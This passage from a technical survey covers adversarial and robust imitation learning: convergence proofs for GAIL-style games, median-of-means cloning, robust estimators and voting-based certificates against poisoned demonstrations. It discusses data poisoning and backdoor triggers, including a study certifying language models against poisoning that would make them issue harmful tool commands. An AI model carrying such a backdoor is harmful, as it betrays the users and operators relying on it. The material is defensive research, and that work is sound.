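Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), built an imitation game on that rule. Their learner knows how the environment works but not what the reward is. It does know k features of each state, such as speed or the absence of a collision, each with a value between −1 and 1. The true reward is a weighted average of the features, and the adversary chooses the weights w. The game is

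max over π, min over w, of w·μ(π) − w·μ_data,

where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy, and μ_data lists the average totals in the demonstrations. The learner wants to beat the demonstrators under whichever reward makes it look worst. Training goes as follows:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Find the best policy for the reward that the current weights define.
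3. Calculate this policy's total for each feature.
4. Multiply each weight by a factor that is smaller the further the policy is ahead of the demonstrators on that feature. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1, and return to step 2.
5. After T rounds, return a mixed policy that draws one of the T policies at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end.

Features on which the learner lags gain influence, so the next policy has to attend to them. Let g be the shortfall in return that the learner can accept. If planning is exact and the demonstrations are long enough, the method needs about

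T = 81·ln k / (2g²(1 − γ)²)

rounds and 18·ln(2k/δ) / (g²(1 − γ)²) demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mixed policy's return is then at least the demonstrators' return, plus the value of the game, minus g. With 10 features, γ = 0.9 and g = 1, on a scale where returns run from −10 to 10, this comes to about 9,300 rounds, and about 10,800 demonstrations for 95% confidence. Doubling the number of features adds only 30% to the rounds, while halving g quadruples them.

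The value of the game cannot be negative. If the adversary fixes the weights first, the learner can choose the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrators', and by the minimax theorem the value is the same whichever player moves first. At least one of the T policies also meets the guarantee by itself, since the mixture's return is the average of theirs. The learner doesn't have the true reward, however, so it can't identify which one.

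When the game's value is positive, the learner beats its demonstrators. Syed and Schapire tested this with a simulated driver who went slowly, tried to hit other cars and left the road on purpose. Abbeel and Ng's older method, which matches the demonstrators' features, reproduced the driver's 2.23 collisions per second. Syed and Schapire's method produced a driver that went at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

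The method's apparent strong resistance to corrupted demonstrations comes from the features, which encode in advance that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. The method also drove at medium speed without a collision when it had no demonstrations at all, so the bad driver's recordings probably contributed nothing. An engineer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include both it and its negative, but then the value of the game drops to zero and the learner goes back to copying the demonstrations.

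### What theorists have proved about GAIL

GAIL's policies and discriminators are usually neural networks, and the learner doesn't know how the environment works. Most of the convergence theory replaces the discriminator with an adversary who picks a reward function r:

min over π, max over r, of J(demonstrators, r) − J(π, r) − ψ(r),

where J is the expected return and ψ is an optional penalty on the reward function. Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, sum up what was known at the time. In the general case, Chen, Wang and colleagues had proved only that training reaches a stationary point, where the gradients vanish but which need not be an equilibrium. Cai and colleagues had proved convergence to the unique equilibrium for linear systems with quadratic costs.

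Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, extended the result to two-layer networks. After T rounds, the learner's shortfall under the worst reward that the adversary's network can represent is of order 1/√T, plus an error from the penalty. The proof relies on very wide networks, whose weights stay so close to their random starting values that the networks behave almost like linear functions. The required width grows as T⁶, so ten times as many rounds require a network a million times as wide.

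Zhang and colleagues also assume that the environment has a nearly linear form and that the learner keeps visiting the places the demonstrators visit. A car that never reaches a junction the demonstrators drove through cannot learn from the adversary's reward for good behaviour there. The theorem does not specify how the learner should explore to keep reaching such places.

Guan and colleagues drop the assumptions of a linear environment and wide networks. They instead require the objective to be strongly concave in the reward's parameters, meaning that it curves downward by at least some minimum amount in every direction. A penalty on large rewards can supply this curvature. In the xy game, subtracting y²/2 from the objective turns the spiral inward. The same steps of 0.1 now shrink the players' distance from equilibrium by nearly 5% each on average, leaving roughly 1% of the starting distance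 after 100 steps.

In their version of GAIL, the adversary takes many steps for each policy step, so the reward is always close to a best response. The theorem covers four standard ways of updating the policy. Three need on the order of 1/g⁴ samples to come within g of the best achievable value, though one of these has a further error if its approximations are poor. The fourth, trust region policy optimisation, is the kind of update Ho and Ermon used. It needs on the order of 1/g³ samples, or 1/g² with an added entropy term.

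The penalty can change the game's equilibrium. A weaker penalty changes it less but supplies less curvature, which slows training. Both theorems concern an average over rounds. Zhang and colleagues' final policy, like Syed and Schapire's, is a mixture of all the policies from training, whereas engineers usually keep only the last policy.

Neither proof requires the expert to perform well. A mixture of careful and reckless driving still matches the behaviour of some policy, and the theorems hold with that policy as the expert if it meets their assumptions. So when a game's target is a corrupted dataset, convergence means that the learner copies the corruption.

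#### Stabilising the discriminator

The target can also be wrong when the data are clean. Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, point out that the expert's policy is not an equilibrium of GAIL with an entropy bonus. When the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so its reward is the same for every action. The entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, then moves the policy away from the expert's. For a single red light at which the demonstrators brake 90% of the time, a bonus with a weight of 0.1 moves the equilibrium to about 86%. The problem disappears without the bonus, which most of Ho and Ermon's original experiments did not use. But even when the expert's policy is an equilibrium, it may not be stable, as the xy game shows.

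Luo and colleagues treat training as a physical system and, borrowing from control theory, add a term to each player's updates that pulls the player towards the desired state. They prove that training with both terms converges if it starts close enough to that state. The proof covers a simplified one-step game in which the players update continuously. It also lets each action's probability change separately, without requiring the probabilities to sum to 1.

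The force on the policy depends on the expert's action probabilities, which the learner is trying to find. The practical version, C-GAIL, therefore keeps only the force on the discriminator, a penalty proportional to (D − 0.5)². Luo and colleagues state that this version has no guarantee, even in the one-step game.

The penalty still works well. It was added to GAIL-DAC, a variant that reuses old experience, and tested on five simulated robots with four demonstrations each, all of them clean. The return varied over a range about ten times smaller on Ant and more than three times smaller on Walker2d, and training on Hopper converged five times as fast. By the end of training, the learner's state distribution was less than half as far from the expert's as it was without the penalty.

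#### A learner that models its environment

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) replaces Zhang and colleagues' assumption about which states the learner visits with a method of exploration. The learner keeps a set of models that fit its observations of the environment so far. Each round, the adversary updates the reward with a no-regret rule, and the learner picks the combination of policy and model with the highest predicted return under that reward. If the prediction is wrong, following the policy produces data that rule the model out. The final policy is again drawn at random from the policies chosen across all rounds.

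With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the number of demonstrations needed is of order

σ²·log|R|/g² + log|R|/g,

where R is the set of candidate reward functions and σ² is the largest variance of the demonstrators' return under any of them. The amount of practice in the environment also grows as 1/g² and depends on how complicated the candidate models are. Apart from logarithmic factors, neither number grows with the length of the task. Li and colleagues also construct a task in which every imitation method needs at least order σ²/g² demonstrations, so only the factor of log|R| leaves room for improvement.

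The theorem assumes that the true environment, the true reward and the optimal policy are among the candidates. Like the GAIL theorems, it guarantees a return close to that of the demonstrators. It does not assume that the demonstrators follow the optimal policy.

Searching over all policies and models at once is impractical, so the experiments used neural networks as an approximation. With 64 clean demonstrations per task, the method scored 5,816 on the humanoid, compared with 1,614 for GAIL and 5,885 for the expert. On Hopper and Walker2d, it roughly matched the best earlier method.

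### Stable training and good play

Experiments can test some of the questions the theorems leave open. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* examined Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a relative of GAIL that imitates motion-capture recordings without seeing any actions. In the test, the policy stopped training after 2, 5 or 10 million samples while the discriminator kept training. Although the policy no longer changed, its rewards varied widely from one attempt to the next. They varied less when the policy had trained for longer.

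A second test retrained the discriminator against the frozen policy. Within 75 updates it distinguished every recorded movement from every imitated one, and its scores for the policy's movements fell to nearly zero. A policy cannot learn from scores that stay almost the same whatever it does. This is a problem for the theory, in which an adversary close to its best response helps convergence. Guan and colleagues avoid the problem by making the objective strongly concave, which keeps the best response from jumping when the policy changes slightly.

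Yet AMP imitated the motions about as well as NEAR, which fixes its reward function before the policy starts training. The average error in walking poses was 0.51 metres for both, and AMP's errors varied less between repeated runs on five of the six motions. These results suggest that a policy can turn out stable even if its reward is erratic during training, though the paper doesn't explain why adversarial training works as well as it does.

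Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) report the opposite case in *KlaskTron-IL*, a benchmark based on Klask, a table game in which two players steer magnetic pegs from under the board to knock a ball into each other's goal. They trained GAIL on it with several safeguards, such as freezing the discriminator whenever it became too accurate. Training was numerically stable, and the discriminator's loss stayed near 0.68 and its accuracy between 55% and 60%. A discriminator that can only guess has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and an accuracy of 50%, so these are roughly the values an engineer would hope to see at equilibrium.

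The policy played badly. It drifted passively towards the centre, and about one episode in five ended with a peg in a goal. It outscored a behaviour-cloning policy, which was also weak, by about 1.36 goals to 1.

Sohm and colleagues then took recorded expert moves and changed only the distance between the peg and the ball. The discriminator always scored the move as more expert-like when the peg was closer, as it should, but its output ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52. Such small differences give the policy very little guidance. Sohm and colleagues do not conclude that this caused the bad play, because the setup had another flaw. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the GAIL policy was allowed 1.0 and commanded exactly that speed on 99.65% of steps. A discriminator that used speed alone should have distinguished the policy from the expert almost every time. The reassuring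 loss therefore probably reflects a weak discriminator more than a good imitation. The GAIL figures come from one trained policy, so another run might give different results.

The two cases show that training curves are a poor guide to policy quality. AMP produced good policies despite fluctuating rewards, while the Klask policy was poor despite a stable discriminator. A loss near ln 2 shows that this discriminator can't separate the policy's data from the demonstrations. Checking whether the policy has matched the demonstrations requires training a new, stronger discriminator on the final policy or comparing the behaviour directly.

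### Which games have which proof

The table sorts the main games by what their authors have proved.

| Game | Do the updates settle at an equilibrium? | What does the equilibrium favour? |
|---|---|---|
| Syed and Schapire | Yes, on average over rounds | A policy at least as good as the demonstrators' |
| GAIL, as analysed by Zhang and colleagues | Yes, on average, with very wide networks | The behaviour in the demonstrations |
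| GAIL, as analysed by Guan and colleagues | Yes, on average, with a strongly concave objective | The behaviour in the demonstrations, apart from the penalty's effect |
| Model-based imitation by Li and colleagues | Yes, on average, if the candidates include the truth | A return close to the demonstrators' |
| C-GAIL | Only in the one-step game, from a nearby start, with both forces | The behaviour in the demonstrations |
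| UID | No proof | The whole dataset, including the bad part |
| RIL-Co | No proof | The clean expert, if its assumptions about the data and labels hold |
| Dasgupta's screening game | No proof | Unknown, since nobody has computed the equilibrium |

The games with convergence proofs learn to imitate whoever supplied the demonstrations. RIL-Co is meant to imitate only the clean expert, but there is no proof that its training converges to the expert's behaviour. One way to close this gap would be to weight the demonstrations so that they match the expert's behaviour, then apply an existing convergence theorem. Wu and colleagues' confidence scores make this possible in principle, provided every score is right. Guan and colleagues' argument should then still apply, though with noisier estimates, because the weights change only the demonstrators' side of the objective. If the scores are wrong,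 training should converge just as reliably to the behaviour represented by the wrongly weighted demonstrations.

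## How much corruption a learner with a fixed dataset can tolerate

Some corrupted datasets contain too little information to identify the expert, even with a game that converges perfectly. In this section, the adversary is a person or a fault that changes the data before training. Two of the methods also have a second player within the training procedure, a rival policy in one and a discriminator in the other.

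### What the recordings cannot settle

When half the dataset is corrupted, a learner can't tell from the recordings alone which of two consistent drivers is the expert, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. If half the drivers brake at red lights and half accelerate, a policy that brakes with probability q is wrong with probability 1 − q if the expert brakes, and with probability q if the expert accelerates, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of these cases.

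The limit of one half applies separately to every situation in which the right action matters, so a learner can fail in rare situations even when the overall corruption rate ε is below one half. Suppose 30 of 1,000 recorded decisions are at red lights on wet roads, and the adversary overwrites 15 of them. The dataset now shows 15 drivers braking there and 15 accelerating, so the learner cannot tell which action is right, although ε is only 1.5%. An adversary who can only add recordings would need 30 of them, or 2.9% of the enlarged dataset. In general, an adversary who can overwrite a share ε of the data can hide the difference between two experts who act differently in at most 2ε of it.

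Something besides the recordings has to break the tie, and the table lists the options. The only new method in the table is Robust Behavior Cloning, from Liu and colleagues, who also defined the overwriting adversary.

| What breaks the tie | Methods that use it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that most of the data are clean | RM-ENT, BCND, WGAIL, RIL-Co, Robust Behavior Cloning | Corrupted data outnumber clean data in a rare situation |
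| A reference set | Dasgupta's screening | The set misses a situation, or the adversary gets recordings into it |
| Rewards | Dasgupta's return check | The reward leaves out something important |
| Confidence labels or rankings | 2IWIL, IC-GAIL, Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning | The labeller consistently misjudges one kind of behaviour |
| Features known to be good or bad | Syed and Schapire's game | Someone gets the sign of a feature wrong |

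WGAIL and RM-ENT sometimes worked even when clean demonstrations were not a majority, because the bad demonstrations were inconsistent with one another. A guarantee can't rely on this inconsistency if an adversary can make the bad demonstrations consistent.

### Median-of-means cloning

Behaviour cloning minimises an average loss, which a single extreme value can shift by any amount. Robust Behavior Cloning replaces the average with a median of means, an older statistical tool.

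Suppose a statistician wants the mean of 1,000 numbers. She splits them at random into 25 blocks of 40, averages each block and takes the middle one of the 25 averages. If an adversary has corrupted 10 of the numbers, they can spoil at most 10 blocks, which leaves at least 15 clean. The median then has at least two clean averages above it and two below, so the adversary can't push it outside the range of the clean averages. But 20 corrupted numbers can spoil 20 blocks, and then the median can be anything. Splitting the data into 50 blocks of 20 leaves at least 30 clean, which is a majority again.

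Smaller blocks have noisier averages, so the adversary can shift the median further. If all 10 spoiled blocks come out high, the median rises to the 13th lowest of the 15 clean averages. For roughly normal data, that is about 0.15 standard deviations of a single number above the true mean. With 20 spoiled blocks out of 50, the shift is about 0.21. Doubling the corruption multiplies the error by about √2, so the squared error grows in proportion to ε.

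Robust Behavior Cloning applies this idea to the log loss. It splits the state-action pairs into blocks and trains a policy π against a rival policy π′:

min over π, max over π′, of the median over blocks j of [ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′)],

where ℓⱼ is the average log loss on block j. The rival looks for a policy that fits the typical block better than π does. Liu and colleagues note that minimising the median of ℓⱼ(π) without a rival also works in practice, but the game is easier to analyse.

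Suppose 30% of the recorded drivers accelerate at red lights, and each block holds a single pair. Ordinary cloning gives a policy π that brakes at red lights 70% of the time. Let the rival brake 99% of the time. When the recorded driver brakes, the loss is 0.36 for π and 0.01 for the rival, a difference of 0.35. When the driver accelerates, the loss is 1.20 for π and 4.61 for the rival, a difference of −3.40. The average difference is −0.78, so ordinary cloning would keep π. But the median difference is 0.35 because most pairs show braking, so π has to move towards the rival.

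Training works as follows:

1. Start with two randomly initialised networks, π and π′.
2. Split the dataset at random into blocks of b pairs, with b at most 1/(3ε).
3. Calculate the difference in loss on every block and find the block with the median difference.
4. Use that block to adjust π so that the difference falls, and π′ so that it rises.
5. Return to step 2 with a new random split.

The limit on the block size b keeps at least two thirds of the blocks clean, but the learner needs an upper estimate of the corruption rate ε to choose b. Blocks can hold up to 33 pairs at a corruption rate of 1%, 3 pairs at 10%, and only one pair at rates above one sixth and up to one third. Above one third, no block size satisfies the limit, even though the theorem is stated for every ε below one half.

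Small blocks also make the objective insensitive to rare situations, even when the data are clean. Suppose two policies differ only at wet red lights, which make up 3% of the pairs. Their losses are equal on every block without such a pair, so if most blocks have none, the median difference is zero and the objective cannot distinguish the policies. A block needs at least 23 pairs to be more likely than not to include a wet red light, and the rule allows blocks that large only if ε is at most about 1.4%. An overwriting adversary could make the two policies impossible to tell apart at a similar corruption level, 1.5%.

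#### The guarantee

The theorem assumes a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's. It measures error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. With probability of at least 1 − c₁δ, for a constant c₁, the average squared distance from the expert, over the states the expert visits, is at most of order

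log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ,

where N is the number of state-action pairs and τ is the value of the objective when training ends. The logarithmic term is the same as for cloning on clean data. τ has a part of order 1/b, and therefore of order ε if the blocks are as large as the rule allows, and a part that reflects imperfect optimisation.

Liu and colleagues' claim that robustness does not increase statistical error is true only of the logarithmic term. More data do not shrink the part of order ε, and no other method could remove it. If two experts differ in a share 2ε of the data and the adversary hides the difference, every learner has an average squared distance of at least ε/2 from one of the experts.

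The bound on return is much looser. The shortfall is at most of order

√(log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ) / (1 − γ)².

With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.9, returns range from 0 to 10. If τ is 0.01 and the unstated constant is 1, the bound is also at least 10, so it rules nothing out.

The proof does not establish the stated rate for the logarithmic term, though the rate may still be right. It multiplies the log-likelihood ratio inside an expectation by N/b, then moves that factor outside. The two expressions are not equal in general, and the difference is in the wrong direction for the bound. Leaving the factor out would give a term of order log|Π|/b, which doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

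The guarantee doesn't cover planted triggers, because it averages over states that the expert visits. The red square that Kalra and colleagues painted on 2.31% of their frames never appears in clean driving, so a policy could match the expert almost perfectly on clean frames and still accelerate whenever the square appears.

#### Experiments with up to 20% corruption

Liu and colleagues tested Robust Behavior Cloning on four simulated robots, with 60,000 state-action pairs for each. They replaced the actions in up to 20% of the pairs, chosen at random, with either extreme values (−1 or +1) or random values in between. Robust Behavior Cloning performed almost as well as cloning on clean data at every corruption rate, while ordinary cloning failed badly. The method also did better than BCND, which can reinforce outliers if they get a high weight early on.

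Another test held ε at 15% and used datasets of 5,000 to 80,000 pairs. Ordinary cloning on the corrupted data did not improve as the dataset grew. Robust Behavior Cloning performed nearly as well as cloning on clean data at every size. It took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as cloning on clean data to reach 95% of the expert's performance, because every update requires computing the loss on the whole dataset.

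These results are strong for random outliers. The theorem allows an adversary to inspect the data and concentrate the corruption in a few situations, but the experiments used wrong actions scattered at random. They also left the states unchanged and did not include a demonstrator who consistently makes the same mistake.

### Discriminators that resist outliers

GAIL's discriminator leads a flexible policy to copy a mixture of good and bad demonstrations. But *Robust Estimation and Generative Adversarial Nets* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that, for a simpler problem, a very similar game can resist contamination about as well as any method could.

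The learner must estimate an unknown vector θ from n points in p dimensions. Under Huber's contamination model, a share 1 − ε of the points comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean θ and variance 1 in every direction, and the remaining share ε comes from any distribution the adversary chooses. The best possible squared error is of order p/n or ε², whichever is larger. With 100 dimensions and 50,000 points, p/n is 0.002, so contamination becomes the main source of error once ε exceeds about 4.5%, and more data then hardly helps. An older estimator, Tukey's median, attains this rate, but the time needed to compute it grows exponentially with p.

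Gao and colleagues replace it with a game between a generator and a discriminator. The generator can only produce Gaussian clouds with unit spread and chooses their centre η. The discriminator D gives every point a score between 0 and 1. In one version, the game is

min over η, max over D, of (average of D over the data) − (average of D over the generated cloud).

The proof goes as follows:

1. Replacing a share ε of the clean points changes the average score by at most ε, however extreme the new points are.
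2. The discriminator can therefore separate the data from the true cloud by at most ε, plus a sampling error of order √(p/n).
3. The generator picks the cloud that is hardest to separate from the data, so its choice does at least as well as the true cloud.
4. The discriminator can then separate the chosen cloud from the true one by at most 2ε plus sampling error.
5. Two Gaussian clouds of equal spread that are hard to separate must have nearby centres, so η is within order ε + √(p/n) of θ.

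Squaring this distance gives the best possible rate. The theorem requires p/n + ε² to be below a small constant, so it does not show that the method works for every ε up to one half.

A second version uses GAIL's logarithmic objective. It needs a discriminator with at least one hidden layer, because without one the discriminator can detect only a difference in averages. The generator can then avoid detection by matching the average of all the data, which is 2.8 when 80% of the points are around 1 and 20% are around 10. With a hidden layer, the estimate stays close to 1.

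The table shows the distance between the estimated and true centres in experiments with 100 dimensions, 50,000 points and ε = 0.2. The true centre is 0 in every coordinate. The last column shows the calculated distance that contamination would move a plain average.

| Contamination centred at, in every coordinate | Logarithmic game, one hidden layer | Difference-of-scores game, no hidden layer | Plain average |
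|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 10.57 | 10 |

Contamination close to the uncorrupted data does the most damage to the logarithmic game, because distant points are easy to recognise as outliers. The difference-of-scores game has the same theoretical guarantee, but it did no better than a plain average against distant contamination. The guarantee applies to the game's solution, which gradient training failed to find because the discriminator got stuck at a local maximum and kept pushing the generator in the wrong direction.

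#### Many small errors instead of a few large ones

The discriminator also has to suit the kind of corruption. In a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator's scores have no upper limit, but they can change only gradually between nearby points. Moving a share ε of the points a distance t can then change the average score by εt, which has no limit as t grows. Liu and Loh (2021), in *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination*, report that Wu and others proved in 2020 that a Wasserstein GAN estimator is not optimal for finding a centre under Huber contamination.

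Liu and Loh study an adversary who can move every point, as long as the average distance moved stays within a small limit. This covers a sensor that reads every distance ten centimetres too long, which would count as 100% corruption under Huber's model. They prove that Wasserstein estimators reach the best possible rate against this adversary in many problems, including finding a centre and fitting a linear regression. Engineers can run the method with ordinary neural networks, but the proofs assume that training finds the global optimum, which nobody can guarantee.

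#### What carries over to imitation

The first four steps of Gao and colleagues' argument hold even if the generator is not Gaussian, and GAIL's mixture solution is consistent with them. If a share ε of the data comes from a non-expert, a policy that copies the whole dataset has a normalized occupancy measure within total variation distance ε of the expert's. Its return is (1 − ε) times the expert's plus ε times the non-expert's. For example, if ε is 0.3, the expert's return is 1,000 and the non-expert's is 0, then the policy's return is 700.

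The fifth step fails for a flexible policy. A Gaussian generator with fixed spread cannot represent the contamination, because it can't move 20% of its points without moving all of them. Such a policy, by contrast, can run 20% of red lights and leave the rest of its driving unchanged, so it can be close to the expert on average without being close in every situation.

Restricting the policy can restore some of the protection. Suppose 30% of drivers accelerate at a red light and the rest brake, and the policy must choose one action there. Always braking differs from the data by 0.3 and always accelerating by 0.7, so the discriminator game favours braking. But this works only where the expert's action is in the majority, and the policy can't imitate an expert who has good reason to act differently in the same situation.

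The theorems assume independent points, but each step of a demonstration depends on the steps before it. Treating each demonstration as one point would make the points independent, but a dataset might then have only 100 points with thousands of dimensions each, and p/n would be far too large. The theorems also require the clean data to come from a known family of distributions. Gao and colleagues extend their result to elliptical distributions whose spread and exact shape the learner doesn't know, but these are still symmetric around their centre. Nobody knows a comparable family for expert driving, and such knowledge would be outside information that helps the learner choose between explanations that fit the data equally well.

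### Certificates from voting

The guarantees so far contain unknown constants, so they don't give an engineer a number for a particular policy, as a certificate does. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides certificates for offline reinforcement learning, in which a learner uses a fixed dataset of trajectories with rewards to find a policy that earns a high return. The adversary knows the whole training procedure and can make up to K changes by adding, removing or replacing trajectories. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because it removes one and adds another.

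The basic method has three steps:

1. Assign each trajectory to one of u partitions by a fixed calculation on its contents, so that changing one trajectory never moves another.
2. Train a separate policy on each partition.
3. In each state, let the policies vote and take the action with the most votes.

The certificate pessimistically assumes that one poisoned trajectory gives the adversary complete control of the policy trained on it. K changes can then switch at most K votes, and each switch narrows the winning action's lead by at most two. If the lead is greater than 2K, the action stays the same. Suppose 38 of 50 policies vote to brake and 12 to accelerate. The lead is 26, so the certificate covers 12 added trajectories or 6 replaced ones.

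The learner can calculate this without a clean dataset. If its dataset is within K changes of the clean one, a lead greater than 2K means that training on the clean data would have produced the same action. The certificate doesn't show whether that action is good.

#### How many trajectories

Wu, Li and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games and a highway-driving simulator. In the most robust state they found for each Atari game, the certificate covered roughly 20 to 25 changes to the dataset. That is about 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories for Freeway, a road-crossing game, and about 0.01% of the 209,049 for Breakout, a bat-and-ball game.

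The number of partitions sets this limit, regardless of dataset size. Even if all 50 policies agree, switching 25 votes produces a tie. Raising the limit to 1% of the Freeway trajectories, or about 1,220 changes, would take more than 2,400 policies in complete agreement, each trained on about 50 trajectories.

In states where one wrong action does a lot of harm, such as when the ball in Breakout is about to reach the bat, the winning action often leads by only a few votes. One remedy is to add up the votes over the last few states. This raised the certified numbers in Freeway, where the right action is usually to keep walking forward, but often lowered them in the other two environments. It also reduced performance on clean data in those two environments, as the table of average rewards for 50 partitions shows.

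| Environment | One policy trained on all the data | Vote in the current state | Votes from four states | Votes from up to five states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 11.9 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 22.5 |

The single Breakout policy's score varied so much between runs (standard deviation 117) that the loss there is uncertain. In Highway, voting in the current state did not reduce performance, but a driver who keeps following votes from earlier states reacts too slowly to traffic.

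A certificate for one action doesn't cover a whole episode, because a changed action leads to states that the original policy never reached. Wu, Li and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower bound on total reward. They gradually increase K, find every action that the adversary could now force, follow each resulting path to its end and record the lowest reward. The number of paths can grow quickly, so they limited these tests to 400 steps in Freeway, 75 in Breakout and 30 in Highway. The method also needs a deterministic environment and a fixed starting state.

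#### From offline reinforcement learning to imitation

The closest recent work on imitation concerns language models. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, use partitions and votes to certify text that a model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Supervised fine-tuning of such a model is a form of behaviour cloning, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The difficulty with episodes also arises here, because a certificate for the tenth token is valid only if the first nine stay the same.

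Ghitu and Wicker distinguish between preventing any change in the chosen action and preventing a particular harmful change. Suppose 20 policies vote to brake, 18 to hold speed and 12 to accelerate. Switching one vote from braking to holding speed creates a tie, so the decision to brake is barely protected. But it takes six switched votes for acceleration to win outright. The reward bound in COPA relies on much the same calculation. The distinction matters even more for a language model, because most changes of wording are harmless.

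They certified that an adversary who modifies up to 0.5% of the dataset could not make a model issue certain harmful commands to its software tools. Voting also reduced the success rate of real backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%, but it requires running every model for each token. Their certificates were much stronger for supervised fine-tuning than for training on people's preferences between answers.

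No one appears to have published a partition certificate for imitation learning in robotics. With a small set of discrete actions, the voting rule would apply unchanged to cloned policies, since it does not depend on how each policy is trained. The obstacle is the amount of data. Bühler and Schutera poisoned a robot arm by adding three episodes to 320 clean ones. Certifying a vote against three additions takes at least seven policies that all agree, each trained on about 46 episodes. The arm's movements are also continuous, so the policies would rarely cast identical votes unless someone first grouped the movements into a few classes.

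Chen, Yong and Sun found direct evidence of this drawback when they compared ways of training three or five cloned policies and combining their outputs. Using more policies generally improved performance, except when each policy trained on a separate part of the demonstrations. Performance was best when every policy trained on the full dataset, but one poisoned demonstration could then influence every vote.

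Whether corruption is counted by frame or by demonstration matters here too. If the 2.31% of frames that Kalra and colleagues marked were spread over every demonstration, every partition would contain poisoned frames and the certificate would cover none of the corruption.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both partitions and votes. They add random noise during training, using differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any few records can affect the result. If returns lie between 0 and B, the expected return after poisoning is at least

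e^(−κ) · (J − Bδ),

where J is the expected return of the same noisy training on clean data, and κ and δ measure how much the permitted poisoning can change the distribution of trained policies. With B = 100, J = 80, κ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the guaranteed return is about 48. The approach also covers continuous actions and environments with randomness.

In tests, the method guaranteed at least half the original return, J, with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. But J is the return of a policy trained with added noise. If that noise lowers performance, half of J may be well below half the return from ordinary training.

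## Noisy demonstrators who can be asked again

A learner with a fixed dataset can only limit the damage from bad recordings. If the learner can still reach the demonstrator, it can ask what to do in any situation, as often as it likes. Sriraman and colleagues worked out how much this helps with their noisy demonstrator, whose action at each step comes from a noise distribution ν with probability η and from the expert otherwise. The learner has to match the clean expert. Errors occur at random regardless of what the learner does, so there is no adversary.

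### Why recordings are not enough

Suppose a delivery route has 100 junctions, and the expert is one of two drivers. Both go straight at the first 99 junctions. At the last junction, one driver always turns left and the other always turns right. A mistake at any earlier junction puts the car on a motorway with no exits, where both drivers behave alike. A mistake at the last junction is equally likely to be a left or a right turn. The learner knows all of this, including η, but not which driver is the expert.

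If the expert made no mistakes, one demonstration would show which driver is the expert. With η = 0.2, a demonstration reaches the last junction with probability 0.8⁹⁹, or about once in 3.9 billion attempts. Demonstrations that don't reach it look the same whichever driver is the expert, so knowing the noise exactly doesn't help.

Sriraman and colleagues prove that no task is much worse than this one. They measure the distance between two policies by the squared Hellinger distance between their trajectories, which is 0 if the policies produce every trajectory equally often and 1 if they have no trajectory in common. With a deterministic expert, the shortfall in return is at most 4R times this distance, where R is the highest possible return. If all the candidate policies in a finite set Π are deterministic, a version of behaviour cloning that corrects for the known noise comes within a distance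 g of the expert, with probability 1 − δ, after a number of demonstrations of order

log(|Π|/δ) / (g · (1 − η)^(H+2)).

In the route example, every method that uses only recordings needs on the order of 1/(1 − η)^(H+1) demonstrations. Foster and colleagues found no such dependence on H for a clean expert.

The exponent includes one factor of 1 − η for each of the H steps, because an error at any step can end the useful part of a demonstration. The other two factors arise because noise makes the drivers harder to tell apart at a single decision. With η = 0.2, each driver turns the intended way at the last junction only 90% of the time, which reduces the distance between their action distributions there from 1 to 0.4.

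| Per-step error rate η | Chance of no noise in 100 steps | Factor 1/(1 − η)^(H+2) for H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | about 190 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 4.9 billion | about 7.7 billion |

The factor stays small as long as η is no larger than about 1/H. Its exponential growth is a worst case that arises in tasks where one error ruins everything that follows. If the motorway had an exit just after each junction, most demonstrations would reach the end of the route despite their mistakes, and recordings would be enough.

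### Asking in the states the learner reaches

The learner can instead drive the route and ask the demonstrator for an action at every junction. The demonstrator still sometimes gives a wrong answer, but nobody carries it out, so the car stays on the route. Both candidate drivers go straight on at the first 99 junctions, so the learner can reach the last one every time. Each answer there is right with probability 0.9, and a majority of three answers is right 97% of the time.

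Sriraman and colleagues show that this holds in general. If the learner's answers are hard to tell from the noisy demonstrator's in the states the learner visits, its policy is close to the clean expert's. For deterministic policies, the conversion factor is of order 1/(1 − η)², which is about 1.6 at η = 0.2, compared with 7.7 billion for recordings. For experts who sometimes act at random, the factor also depends on whether the noise drowns out the expert's rarer actions, and in the worst case it grows with the square root of H.

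Their algorithm, NAIL, collects labels where the learner goes, as DAgger does, but it allows for errors in those labels:

1. Give every candidate policy the same weight.
2. Average the candidates' action probabilities by weight, and run the resulting policy for one episode.
3. Ask the noisy demonstrator for an action a′ in each state s of that episode, without carrying it out.
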